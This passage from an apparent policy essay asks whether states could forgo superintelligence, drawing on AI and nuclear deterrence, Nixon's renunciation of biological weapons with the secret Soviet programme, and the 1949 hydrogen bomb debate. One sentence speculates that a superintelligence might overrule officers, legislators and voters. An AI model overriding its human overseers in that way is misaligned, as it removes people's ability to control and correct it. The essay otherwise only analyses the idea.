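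The leap has to be sudden because military advantage is relative. If superintelligence improved a country's forces gradually, other states could start their own projects and keep up. They might also recognise early where the leading project was heading and use threats or force to stop it. Katzke and Futerman limit the argument to superintelligence for this reason. They accept that with human-level AI, a state might gain more by spreading the technology through its economy than by developing it first.

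Meeting both conditions at once would be hard. To overcome nuclear deterrence by physical means, a state would need enormous numbers of underwater sensors, satellites and interceptors, and its rivals would see it deploying them. Winter-Levy points out that better software for analysing intelligence would be much less visible, because the state would already be collecting the data. A sudden breakthrough would therefore probably have to depend on software, whether for hacking or for finding hidden weapons. But the attacker could not fully test that software before risking nuclear retaliation against its own cities.

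### Whether AI could defeat nuclear retaliation

Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official interviewed alongside Winter-Levy, lists three ways to remove an enemy's second-strike capability. A state could destroy all of the enemy's weapons in one attack, cut the communications that carry the order to fire, or shoot down whatever the enemy launches.

Submarines are probably the hardest weapons to find. They can stay submerged for months in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and seawater blocks radar. Sound travels further, but nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI could help find them by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites that look for a submarine's wake on the surface. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) also proposes using satellites with lasers to detect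 submarines up to 200 metres down in clear weather, and underwater drones to follow each submarine once a satellite has found it.

Winter-Levy doubts that these methods would be reliable enough. Defenders could jam the sensors or play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. Russian and Chinese submarines also tend to stay near home, where they are easier to protect. Fearon passes on a suggestion that countries could move their submarines to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Qinghai Lake, where no enemy navy could follow. But Pimpale's side has some historical support. At times between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow stretches of sea. Its tracking was never good enough to make a disarming attack possible, though, and a single surviving submarine today could carry as many as 200 warheads.

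Russia and China also keep missiles on trucks, which seem easier for AI to find. The United States probably has more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and machine learning is well suited to searching them. But defenders can respond cheaply and without advanced AI by hanging netting over roads, building decoy trucks, driving faster and moving under heavy cloud.

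The attacker has to succeed nearly every time. Suppose it must destroy 200 launchers and has a 99% chance of finding and hitting each one. If those chances are independent, its chance of destroying all 200 is only about 13% (0.99^200). To have a 99% chance of destroying them all, it would need a 99.995% chance against each launcher. In practice, a trick that hid one launcher would probably hide others too. That makes complete success more likely than under independence, but a failure would leave more launchers intact.

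A missile defence system could make up for some of these failures by shooting down the missiles that survived. It would have less than 30 minutes to track and destroy missiles travelling at up to 20 times the speed of sound, and to tell the warheads from cheap decoys. Winter-Levy says the United States is considering a system that could cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's. A country facing a perfect missile defence could still smuggle a nuclear bomb into a port or send one by underwater drone. Russia is already developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, Poseidon, that could reportedly travel thousands of miles.

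Pimpale replies that AI could make defence cheap. If an interceptor costs $10 million and a missile costs $1 million, the attacker can always afford to overwhelm the defence. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the other side's missiles still cost $1 million, the defender would have the advantage. These prices are illustrative, but they assume a hundredfold fall in cost, whereas Pimpale forecasts a fall of about tenfold by the mid-2030s. That would only bring the interceptor down to the price of the missile, before counting the interceptors spent on decoys.

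Even a tenfold fall in costs looks ambitious on Pimpale's own evidence. Research and administration make up 49% to 69% of spending at the rocket companies Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach a factor of ten, the companies would also have to cut the cost of making and launching rockets by at least two-thirds. Pimpale expects some of those savings to come from cheaper components, and expects defence projects to save more than commercial ones because they involve more paperwork. An attacker that had already destroyed most of its enemy's missiles would also need far fewer interceptors. The forecast could prove right, but only if several large savings arrive together and the other side fails to find cheap countermeasures.

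Nuclear command systems are harder to assess, because nobody outside government knows how vulnerable they are to hacking. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, suggests that states could thoroughly isolate these systems from outside networks. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground, and British submarines carry sealed letters that may tell their commanders whether to retaliate if the government no longer exists. Winter-Levy thinks a cyberattack might give an attacker more time, but the attacker couldn't test it on the real system first without appearing to start a nuclear war.

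These analyses assume that the attacker has to be nearly certain of destroying everything. Most academics who study deterrence agree, because even a tenth of Russia's arsenal could devastate the United States. However, US policy has long favoured damage limitation, the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. A government that takes this view could gain something from AI that let it destroy most of an enemy's weapons. For example, it might make more credible threats in a crisis, even if it would never choose to start a war. How much damage is acceptable is a political judgement that AI can't settle.

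The other large uncertainty is speed. Winter-Levy and Lalwani concede that their conclusions could change if AI went from below human level to far above it within weeks or months, because defenders might not have time to respond. Superintelligence might also invent methods that nobody has thought of. Fearon argues that if we assume AI could have any power that physics permits, the only sensible policy is to destroy it immediately, since nobody could trust even their own government with it. This is a fair criticism of how people argue, but it doesn't show that unexpected methods are impossible. The better argument is that a leader would still have to trust an untested machine's assurance that no enemy warhead would survive.

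A disarming attack by a superintelligence on Russia, China or the United States looks possible but not reliable. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) argues that if nuclear deterrence holds, the winner of the race will not rule the world. The winner could still be overwhelmingly stronger than any country without nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed ally, which would be a very large military gain, though not a decisive strategic advantage.

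### The case that adoption matters more than invention

Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe doubt the importance of a sudden lead for a different reason. In their 2023 article "Engines of Power", they compare AI to electricity, a general-purpose technology with uses throughout the economy and the armed forces. They argue that such technologies change military power broadly but slowly, and mostly benefit countries whose industries can put them to use, even if another country made the crucial invention.

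*Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) describes how the British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but at first imagined using its planes to spot targets for battleships. The American and Japanese navies turned carriers into mobile airfields and transformed naval warfare. Horowitz expects military AI to spread quickly if it resembles the AI that companies sell to shops and farms. But if the best military systems come from secret defence research, or need computing power that only the richest countries can afford, the first countries to develop them could keep a larger advantage.

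Horowitz deliberately wrote about narrow AI, which does one task, rather than superintelligence. Electricity spread slowly partly because people had to redesign factories around it. Superintelligence might do the redesigning itself, and robots might build the new factories. The objection to expecting sudden dominance therefore seems strong for human-level AI but weaker for superintelligence. It still has some force, because officers, legislators and voters would have to agree to the changes unless the AI could overrule them.

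Technology also spreads by theft. Aschenbrenner considered security at American laboratories so poor in 2024 that China could easily steal their main research ideas, or even a finished model. He presented this as a reason to improve security, but it also weakens the case for racing, because a country that can't protect what it builds may spend heavily on a lead that its rival acquires at little cost.

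If Ding, Dafoe and Horowitz's argument also holds for superintelligence, a country could forgo it and lose little military power, provided it made good use of less advanced AI. Widespread adoption of less advanced AI would then substitute for superintelligence militarily as well as economically.

### What governments appear to believe

Most confident predictions of military dominance through superintelligence come from people outside government. The best-known official body to take up the idea is the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created to advise it. In 2024 the Commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence, which it defined as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. However, the Commission can't pass laws or fund such a programme. Katzke and Futerman wrote the following month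 that the idea had not significantly influenced US military or industrial policy. They found that the dominant view in American politics was still that the country should keep a general technological lead over China.

The Trump administration set out a similar view in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. It described a race for "global dominance" in AI and predicted that whoever had the largest AI ecosystem would set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. It also complained that large organisations were adopting AI too slowly. The administration tied national strength to having more computing power, users and applications than China, which is closer to Ding and Dafoe's view than to Aschenbrenner's.

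A government that expected world dominance within a few years would probably want to run the project itself, as the United States did with the atomic bomb. Private investors are instead paying for most of the American AI buildout. This suggests that the US government doesn't expect such dominance, though officials might think companies would get there faster, and a secret programme could exist. Still, it's hard to find a public commitment showing that the government has staked its security on reaching superintelligence first.

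Officials have heard the argument, but expert advice to them is divided. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, RAND's Frelinger and Mueller (2026) warn that an all-out race driven by the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting advantage would itself endanger the United States. They recommend making the country resilient to whatever AI its rivals develop. RAND advises the government but doesn't speak for it.

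Statements by heads of state are also weak evidence of what states expect. In 2017 Vladimir Putin said that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world", which sounds like a belief in decisive strategic advantage. But the remark committed him to nothing, and he was talking about AI in general. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that AI must never replace human judgement in decisions to launch nuclear weapons, as the retired American general Jack Shanahan recounts in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025). The agreement shows that both leaders saw some danger in combining AI with nuclear weapons, but not that either expected AI to make those weapons useless.

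Some of the boldest claims about China's intentions come from American AI companies. Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic told a Senate committee in December 2025 that the Chinese Communist Party seeks "run-the-table dominance" in the most critical technologies. Anthropic has also called the prospect of the party leading in AI one of the greatest threats to a successful transition to advanced AI. The company may well be right about the party's ambitions, but it has Chinese competitors and an interest in how Washington treats them. Wanting to dominate technology in general also does not necessarily mean trying to build superintelligence. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 about what would happen "if and when" the party woke up to advanced AI, which implies that he thought it had not yet done so, and he admitted that he did not know its intentions.

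China's published plans mostly emphasise adoption. In 2017 the government set a goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 set targets for adoption of AI agents and smart devices of above 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Alibaba has a roadmap to superintelligence, but that doesn't show that China's leaders share the company's goal. Published plans can't rule out a secret project, and the chips and data centres that China needs for wide adoption would also be useful for building superintelligence.

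So neither government has publicly committed to the view that superintelligence would bring a decisive strategic advantage. This weakens the claim that states already consider superintelligence too valuable to forgo, but their positions could change quickly. IAPS expects China's awareness to grow greatly as AI improves. Karl Mueller, in Kreps and colleagues' collection, warns that leaders act on what they believe about a technology, so a state might attack a rival's AI project because it wrongly feared losing its ability to retaliate. A government that saw even a one-in-twenty chance that a rival could escape nuclear retaliation might refuse to stop its own work unless it could verify that the rival had stopped too.

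## Biological weapons: renounced by the United States, secretly expanded by the Soviet Union

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon gave up America's biological weapons without asking the Soviet Union to do the same, and with no means of checking whether it would. Biological weapons use bacteria, viruses or other organisms to spread disease among people, animals or crops. The usual explanation for Nixon's decision, that the weapons were useless, is too simple, partly because Soviet leaders, who also had nuclear weapons, went on to build a far larger biological programme in secret. If the weapons had been useless, giving them up would reveal little about whether states can refuse a valuable technology.

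### Nixon's decision

The American programme began during the Second World War. By the late 1960s the Army had the lethal bacteria that cause anthrax and tularaemia, three agents meant to incapacitate, and two toxins (poisons made by living organisms). It stored bomblets and spray tanks filled with these agents in refrigerated bunkers and vans at Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas. According to *Biological warfare*, in Issues in Science and Technology, the programme had "finally reached fruition" after 25 years of work just as Nixon decided to end it.

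By then the programme had become an embarrassment. In March 1968 nerve gas from an Army test apparently killed about 6,000 sheep in Utah, and American troops were using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. These were chemical agents, but critics tended to attack chemical and biological weapons together. *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001) traces the policy review to April 1969, when Defense Secretary Melvin Laird asked for one because he expected the criticism to grow. The president's scientific advisers did their own study that summer and recommended renouncing biological weapons and destroying the stocks.

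Nixon announced on 25 November 1969 that the country would renounce biological weapons and keep only defensive research. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), which recorded the decision, also told officials to stop using the phrase "chemical and biological warfare" and to treat the two separately. That allowed the United States to keep roughly 30,000 tons of chemical agents. Nixon extended the ban to toxins in February 1970, and the Pentagon drew up plans to destroy its biological stocks, which included more than 200 pounds of anthrax.

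### What officials thought the weapons were worth

Two weeks before the announcement, Nixon's advisers received the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), a secret report that set out the arguments on both sides. The case for keeping lethal biological weapons was that they might help deter other countries from using theirs, that they cost very little to keep as a hedge against surprises, and that the country could not rebuild them quickly in a crisis. The case against was that nobody could be certain how far a disease would spread, that the United States didn't seem to need biological weapons to deter a strategic biological attack, and that keeping them would hinder arms control.

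The group saw somewhat more use for germs that incapacitate. Commanders might use them to weaken defenders before an amphibious landing or to disable troops behind the front, and might kill fewer people than bombs would. However, most governments would consider their first use illegal, and an enemy might see no clear difference between an incapacitating disease and a lethal one.

A summary by the staff of the National Security Council concluded more bluntly that lethal biological weapons had "no clearly defined military utility", because they were unreliable and slow and would probably be redundant in an all-out nuclear war. The State Department's *Talking Points Prepared for the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, notes for Henry Kissinger to use at a meeting that October, called the idea of deterring or retaliating with germs "doubtful at best". Only the Joint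 Chiefs of Staff seemed likely to defend the weapons, and even they were not very enthusiastic. When officials turned to toxins in December, the chiefs thought only one, an incapacitant, deserved further research.

The budget also suggests that the United States expected little from biological weapons. The programme cost $36.4 million a year, less than 0.05% of American defence spending, and most of the money went on research. That is a little over $300 million in today's money, less than 0.5% of the commitments that Anthropic alone must meet within 12 months. The Army had only eight aircraft spray systems for biological agents. It had approved a biological warhead for one missile, the Sergeant, but had not produced the warhead in quantity.

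These valuations are not entirely independent of the decision. Laird had asked for the review because the programme was a political burden, and the staff summary counted political drawbacks alongside military ones. The Pentagon had also been cutting biological research since 1964, so the small arsenal partly reflected earlier doubts about the weapons. Some soldiers had valued them much more highly. J. H. Rothschild, a retired general who had run the programme, claimed in 1964 that spraying brucellosis bacteria over the Soviet Union could stop a Soviet invasion of Western Europe.

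### The Pacific trials

The strongest evidence that biological weapons might work came from trials at sea. *Live Ammo*, an article about the sailors involved, explains that the main weakness of chemical and biological weapons in the 1950s was their unpredictability, which Defense Secretary Robert McNamara tried to correct with Project 112. The project's test centre carried out 50 of its 134 planned trials and cancelled the rest, according to the Department of Defense's *Project 112 Tests Chart Archive*. Some trials involved chemical weapons, and many used harmless bacteria in place of dangerous ones.

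The trials were partly rehearsals for attack. The Deployment Health Support Directorate's *Big Tom* (2002) describes one as a test of whether a biological attack on a group of islands was feasible and how best to deliver it. Researchers released harmless substitutes and measured how far the cloud drifted and how much jungle it covered. Another trial, Shady Grove, used the organisms that cause Q fever and tularaemia, according to Deseret News' *The Pentagon described the 12 tests as*. In September and October 1968, a ship and five Army tugboats took part in a test of a bacterial toxin at Eniwetok Atoll in the Marshall Islands.

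The Army calculated that a single weapon in the Eniwetok test had covered 2,400 square kilometres, about three times the area of New York City, and would have made 30% of a susceptible population ill (Army report, quoted in Ed Regis, *The Biology of Doom*, 1999). William Patrick, a senior scientist in the programme, later told Richard Preston of *The New Yorker* that about half the monkeys exposed on barges in trials near Johnston Atoll had died. Patrick took this as proof that germs could be strategic weapons.

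That conclusion was probably reasonable about the size of the area, but less so about reliability. Wind is steadier over open ocean than over a city, where buildings also break up a cloud and shelter some of the people. The Eniwetok agent was a toxin, which cannot multiply or pass from one person to another, so the test provided no evidence about epidemics. It is also uncertain how well results in monkeys predict the number of people a given dose would kill.

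Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and former colleague of Kissinger's, pressed these doubts on the government. He granted in *Behind the Nixon Policy for Chemical and Biological Warfare*, edited from testimony to the Senate in April 1969, that a single aircraft might attack many thousands of square miles if the germs worked anywhere near as well as they could in theory. A bomber carrying nerve gas might kill most unprotected people in about five square miles, roughly the area of high mortality at Hiroshima. But people vary greatly in their resistance to infection and many germs die quickly in the air, so an attack meant to kill a city might kill very few people, and one meant only to make soldiers ill might kill a great many.

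An attacker also had reason to fear for its own side. The Army planned to use diseases that do not normally pass between people, but Meselson warned that bacteria or viruses released in such quantities might infect birds, rodents or insects and come back in a more contagious form. He thought even testing live weapons in the open endangered the whole human species. A footnote in the interagency report, however, said that tests to date suggested commanders could control biological agents, given large safety zones, except in a strategic attack.

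The delay before people fell ill mattered more against some enemies than others. A weapon that takes several days to work is nearly worthless to a commander trying to take a hill, but a government that wanted to ruin a country that had no nuclear weapons could accept the delay. Against a nuclear power the delay would be disastrous, because the victims would still have all their missiles and several days to fire them.

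### A cheap weapon that would mainly help weaker states

Meselson thought biological weapons were "ridiculous" as strategic weapons against a nuclear power, because however many people they killed, they could not damage its missiles, and it could still retaliate. Their lighter weight would also have made little difference, because thermonuclear warheads were already so small compared with the missiles and aircraft that carried them.

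Senator Stuart Symington objected that an enemy might release germs secretly from a submarine, and the Americans might never learn who had done it. Meselson replied that the enemy could not count on staying unidentified, and would be risking retaliation from an undamaged nuclear arsenal. The staff summary gave Symington's objection more weight, stating that a secret attack could kill a large part of the population and that it might be impossible to identify the attacker. But an American stock of anthrax would not have helped in that case, because the government could not retaliate with any weapon without knowing who had attacked.

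Meselson told the senators that countries without nuclear weapons could threaten a large city much more simply and cheaply with germs than with an atomic bomb. Meselson (1969) concluded in *The United States and the Geneva Protocol of 1925* that America's main interest in lethal germ weapons was to keep other countries from getting them. By developing and testing such weapons, the United States was giving those countries reasons to want them. He recommended only that the United States ratify the Geneva Protocol, a treaty against using gas or germs first in war. Nixon went much further, though he also sent the protocol to the Senate.

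This argument is about relative power. A weapon that lets a poor country threaten a rich one is bad for the rich country, even if it works perfectly. The better and cheaper the weapon is, the more the rich country has to lose when others acquire it. Iraq, which had no nuclear weapons, later did roughly what Meselson feared when it filled bombs and missile warheads with anthrax and botulinum toxin before the 1991 Gulf War.

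Jonathan Tucker's history of the decision, *A Farewell to Germs* (2002), describes several motives for it: military doubts about the weapons, the wish to stop them spreading, and the political credit available to a president fighting an unpopular war. According to his speechwriter William Safire, Nixon made the same military argument as Meselson: "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em." Nixon also seems to have cared a good deal about the credit. The day after the announcement, he had Kissinger tell the White House staff that his predecessor, Lyndon Johnson, could never have achieved it.

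Nixon therefore gained much of the benefit of renouncing the weapons, while the loss fell on an Army programme with few defenders. He also kept some ability to resume production. According to Kissinger's notes, the country could quickly return to making agents for attack with its research and production plant intact. The interagency report estimated that even starting from scratch would take only two or three years. The government later converted the Pine Bluff plant to civilian research, which made the longer estimate more realistic.

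### The convention

In July 1969 Britain had proposed a treaty to ban the production, possession and use of biological weapons. The British draft allowed members to ask the United Nations to investigate a suspected violation, but provided for no routine inspections. It also did not specify how much production or testing would be consistent with defensive work, such as making vaccines. According to the staff summary, the United States could support the treaty only if it limited its own programme to defence.

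American officials knew they could not enforce the treaty. The interagency report warned that the United States could not detect violations by its own means alone, and that accepting one unverifiable treaty would make it harder to refuse others. But the report also noted that if the United States was going to give up the weapons anyway, signing would not make it any less safe. A ban might at least discourage other countries. Because the United States had already decided to renounce the weapons, cheating by others seemed much less important.

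The Soviet Union at first wanted one treaty covering both chemical and biological weapons, with each country policing itself, but it accepted a separate biological treaty in 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. Members may still hold germs and toxins in types and quantities that they can justify for peaceful or protective purposes. A member that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

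### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union signed the convention on the first day and agreed to be one of its three official custodians, with the United States and Britain. It already had a biological weapons programme, dating from the 1920s, and greatly expanded it within about two years of signing. The fullest account is Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program: A History* (2012). The government created an apparently civilian organisation, Biopreparat, to run a secret effort called Ferment, which used genetic engineering to produce germs not found in nature. Researchers worked on diseases including plague, smallpox and anthrax, and tried to make bacteria resistant to antibiotics.

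Ken Alibek, who was second in command of Biopreparat before emigrating to the United States in 1992, estimated that the programme employed about 60,000 people at its height. He also said that one plant, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, could have produced 300 tonnes of anthrax in 220 days, more than 3,000 times the 200 pounds the Americans had planned to destroy. The comparison is a little unfair because it sets a production capacity against a stockpile, and some of Alibek's claims are hard to check. But historians do not seriously dispute that the Soviet programme was much larger than the American one.

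Outsiders also found the Soviet programme very hard to confirm. In April 1979 a military plant in Sverdlovsk leaked anthrax spores, and at least 66 people died. The Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat. Meselson at first found this plausible, but he later led a team to the city that traced the deaths to a narrow strip of land downwind of the plant. Western intelligence agencies had suspected a weapons programme for years, but they learned its real extent only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

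When the Soviet Union made this choice, it already had enough nuclear weapons to destroy American cities, and it stood to lose if smaller neighbours acquired germ weapons, so Meselson's argument should have applied to it as well. If having a substitute were enough to make a state give up a weapon, the Soviet Union would have kept to the treaty.

The Soviet Union may have acted partly out of suspicion, since many Soviet officials believed that Nixon's renunciation was a trick. The Americans kept a secret defensive programme that could have concealed offensive work, and in 1975 a Senate committee revealed that the CIA had kept a small collection of agents, including 100 grams of anthrax, in violation of Nixon's order. Wampler suggests that such revelations probably encouraged the Soviet programme, but they can't explain why it first expanded, because Biopreparat already existed by 1975. Leitenberg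 and Zilinskas also describe American deception operations that fed Moscow false hints of a secret biological programme. If Soviet leaders believed these hints, American intelligence helped to provoke the programme that Nixon's decision should have discouraged.

Soviet scientists such as Yuri Ovchinnikov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, had reason to want the programme whether or not anyone ever found a use for the weapons, because it brought money to their field. Stalin's government had suppressed genetics for years, leaving Soviet biology far behind the West. In the early 1970s, Ovchinnikov persuaded the leadership that genetic engineering could produce new kinds of weapon, and the military money that followed helped to rebuild the field.

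The generals may also have hoped that genetic engineering would fix the faults that had put the Americans off. A germ that survived longer in the air and resisted antibiotics would be more reliable and harder to treat. If so, they were betting on future weapons rather than the ones that existed in 1969. But there is little evidence of how Soviet generals planned to use biological weapons, and nobody in Moscow may ever have compared the likely military gain with the cost. Leitenberg and Zilinskas conclude that the programme was hugely expensive and added nothing to the country's security.

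Whatever its motive, the Soviet government ran little risk of exposure, because it had no inspectors to deceive and faced no hostile newspapers or elected legislators at home. US officials considered the political damage from keeping lethal weapons "unacceptable", but Soviet leaders faced hardly any as long as the programme stayed secret.

### The convention in 2026

Governments have never agreed on a way to check compliance. After Yeltsin's admission, Russia, the United States and Britain began visiting some of one another's sites, but this ended within a few years. Other members spent the late 1990s negotiating a protocol that would have added monitoring. In July 2001 the administration of George W. Bush rejected it, doubting that it could catch cheats and fearing that inspectors would expose defensive research and companies' trade secrets.

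As of 2026, the convention has more than 180 members but still no inspectorate. Members have promised to submit annual declarations about their laboratories, but many do not. A working group set up in 2022 has discussed verification, and in September 2025 President Donald Trump promised an American effort to enforce the convention with the help of AI. The State Department has said in recent years that Russia and North Korea have offensive programmes; both countries deny this. A ban on biological weapons made with AI, which campaigners proposed in 2026, would face the same difficulty with verification.

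Arms-control specialists usually blame this on the nature of the work, since vaccine and weapons factories use much of the same equipment and a small laboratory can do dangerous research. That is only part of the explanation, because inspectors should have been able to detect a programme with 60,000 staff and purpose-built factories. In 1972 the superpowers made little effort to find out whether inspection could work, partly because the Americans thought they could tolerate Soviet cheating.

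### Whether the weapons were useless

The biological weapons Nixon gave up do not seem to have been useless, although people who say they were can cite his own officials. Technical evidence suggested that a few aircraft might spread disease over an area the size of a small country. Meselson's case for restraint would also make little sense if the weapons were useless, because there would be no reason to worry about poor countries acquiring them.

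In 1969, biological weapons added little to what the United States could already do with nuclear weapons, which could explain why it renounced them. Britain fits this explanation too, since it dropped its offensive biological work in the 1950s, after it had built an atomic bomb. But the Soviet Union expanded its program even though it also had nuclear weapons. Mistrust, ambitious scientists, hopes for genetic engineering and the absence of public criticism all pushed it toward expansion, and two superpowers are too few to establish what made the difference.

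A mistake in the interagency report suggests that the Americans may have undervalued biological weapons. The report said that no country was known to have used them in modern war, but Japan had dropped plague-carrying insects on China during the Second World War. The attacks caused outbreaks that killed many civilians, but they did not win the war and also made some Japanese troops ill. Knowing more about the attacks would probably have strengthened both the case for keeping the weapons and the case for giving them up.

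### How the case bears on superintelligence

The American renunciation is a weak counterexample to the claim that superintelligence is too valuable to forgo. Biological weapons were slow and offered no overwhelming advantage against a nuclear power, so Barnett and colleagues' argument does not apply to them. The United States also had a substitute. Because the Soviet Union continued its program, humanity as a whole did not forgo the technology.

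It was also fairly safe for the United States to fall behind in biological weapons. If the Soviet Union cheated, the United States could rely on its nuclear weapons for the two or three years it would need to rebuild its own programme. In Aschenbrenner's account of superintelligence, a delay of that length could be decisive. A government that believed this would have to take a rival's cheating more seriously than Nixon's officials did.

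The Soviet case is a bigger problem for the claim than the American one, because it weakens the premise that states act on expected payoff. The Soviet Union spent heavily on weapons of doubtful military use, in breach of a treaty it had helped to write. If states sometimes develop technologies out of suspicion, or because influential scientists want the money, then a country's race towards superintelligence is poor evidence that the expected benefits are real. These motives are also a reason to expect races for technologies that are not worth having.

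Meselson's argument about weaker states might also apply to superintelligence. If theft and falling training costs would soon spread it to many governments and groups, the strongest country might be better off if nobody built it. However, this holds only if the first country to build superintelligence could not stop others from building it too. A decisive strategic advantage would let it stop them, which germ weapons never did for their owners.

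U.S. officials worried about epidemics and about poorer countries copying biological weapons, but they expected to lose almost nothing by giving the weapons up. They never had to decide whether to accept a risk of catastrophe for a large military gain.

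## The hydrogen bomb: built despite warnings of catastrophe

American officials did face that choice in the autumn of 1949. The hydrogen bomb, which they called the Super, uses an ordinary atomic bomb to heat forms of hydrogen until their nuclei fuse. Scientists expected it to release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as existing bombs. The government's leading scientific advisers warned that it could threaten the future of the human race. Three months later, President Harry Truman ordered work on it to go ahead.

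### The Baruch Plan

The United States had already offered, on its own terms, to give up atomic weapons. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented the American plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic work, starting with the uranium mines, and inspect every country for secret plants. No great power could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the controls were working.

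The Soviet government proposed the opposite order, in which countries would ban and destroy atomic weapons first and negotiate controls later, and it insisted on keeping its veto. Either order left one side exposed. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and given up its own atomic project while the Americans still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the Americans would have destroyed their bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some.

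A better order might not have helped. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin had launched a crash programme to build an atomic bomb, according to the historian David Holloway in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*. Stalin feared that the Americans would use their monopoly to pressure him, and he became more stubborn in negotiations to avoid looking weak. The UN commission suspended its work in July 1949, and the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb a month later.

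### The advisers' report

An American plane over the North Pacific picked up radioactive debris from the Soviet test, and Truman announced the test on 23 September. Lewis Strauss, one of five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons programme, soon proposed an effort on the Super comparable to the Manhattan Project. The Commission asked for the opinion of its General Advisory Committee, chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. Eight of the committee's nine members met in Washington at the end of October. The ninth, the chemist Glenn Seaborg, was in Europe but had written to Oppenheimer that he could not conclude the country should hold back.

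The General Advisory Committee (1949) gave the Super a better than even chance of working within five years, so doubts about feasibility don't explain its advice. It also saw no upper limit to the weapon's power, because a designer could keep adding deuterium, a cheap form of hydrogen. The weight an aircraft could carry would limit the bomb's size, but a ship could carry a far larger one.

All eight members opposed an all-out effort. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, wanted the United States to renounce the Super unconditionally. They wrote that the dangers to mankind "wholly outweigh any military advantage". They argued that a weapon suited to devastating huge areas would kill huge numbers of civilians, that a few very large explosions might spread dangerous radioactivity around the world, and that owning the weapon would turn world opinion against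 the United States.

In a separate opinion, the physicists Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi called the Super "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and proposed that the United States invite other countries to join it in pledging not to develop or build the weapon. According to *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989), Fermi reluctantly accepted that the United States would have to develop it if the Soviet Union did. Game theorists would call this a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does.

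Both groups argued that the United States already had a substitute, because it could retaliate adequately against a Soviet Super with its large stock of atomic bombs. Their argument had some basis in physics. The area a blast destroys grows roughly as the two-thirds power of its energy, so a bomb with 1,000 times the energy destroys only about 100 times the area. A hundred ordinary bombs could therefore do the same damage with a tenth of the energy. The physicist Hans Bethe later proposed a very large fission bomb as another substitute, and in November 1952 the United States tested a 500-kiloton one, about 37 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

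The committee did not oppose nuclear weapons in general. In the same report, it recommended producing more material for atomic bombs and adapting them for the battlefield. Several members had changed their minds about the Super more than once. Fermi opposed it in late 1945, supported work on it from 1947 and opposed it again in October 1949. Nine days before the meeting ended, Oppenheimer wrote to Conant that it would be folly to oppose exploring the weapon.

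### The case for building it

The Atomic Energy Commission split three to two against developing the Super "at this time". Its chairman, David Lilienthal, sent Truman the members' views in a memorandum published in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949, National Security Affairs*. All five agreed the Super might not greatly increase the area America could destroy by 1956, compared with building more atomic bombs. They also thought the Soviet Union could probably develop it about as quickly as the United States. Gordon Dean, in the minority with Strauss, wanted to approach Moscow secretly about controls and go ahead if that failed. He thought publicly renouncing the Super would give the Soviet Union a potential monopoly.

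Strauss made the same point in his *Letter to President Harry S Truman* (1949). He thought it unwise to renounce any weapon that an enemy could reasonably be expected to have, and doubted that "a government of atheists" would give one up for moral reasons. He also thought that the Kremlin would not believe an American promise, and that a later reversal might look like a sign of hostile intent. The Commission had told Truman that about ten Supers might dangerously pollute the atmosphere, but Strauss wrote that newer studies put the number at many hundreds.

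Edward Teller, the weapon's most persistent scientific advocate, told colleagues at Los Alamos in October that America's situation would be "hopeless" if the Soviet Union demonstrated a hydrogen bomb first. He had written to Fermi in 1945 that if the weapon was possible, people could delay it by some years but not prevent it. Barnett and colleagues now make almost exactly the same argument about AI.

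Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, gave Truman the fullest account of what the Super might do. McMahon calculated that one Super might destroy 1,000 square miles, which would otherwise take about 143 atomic bombs. An attacker who used half a dozen Supers on industrial areas could save hundreds of atomic bombs for use against air and naval bases, greatly reducing the enemy's ability to retaliate. This comes close to describing a decisive strategic advantage. McMahon estimated that development would cost only $200 million to $300 million, less than a sixth of the cost of the Manhattan Project.

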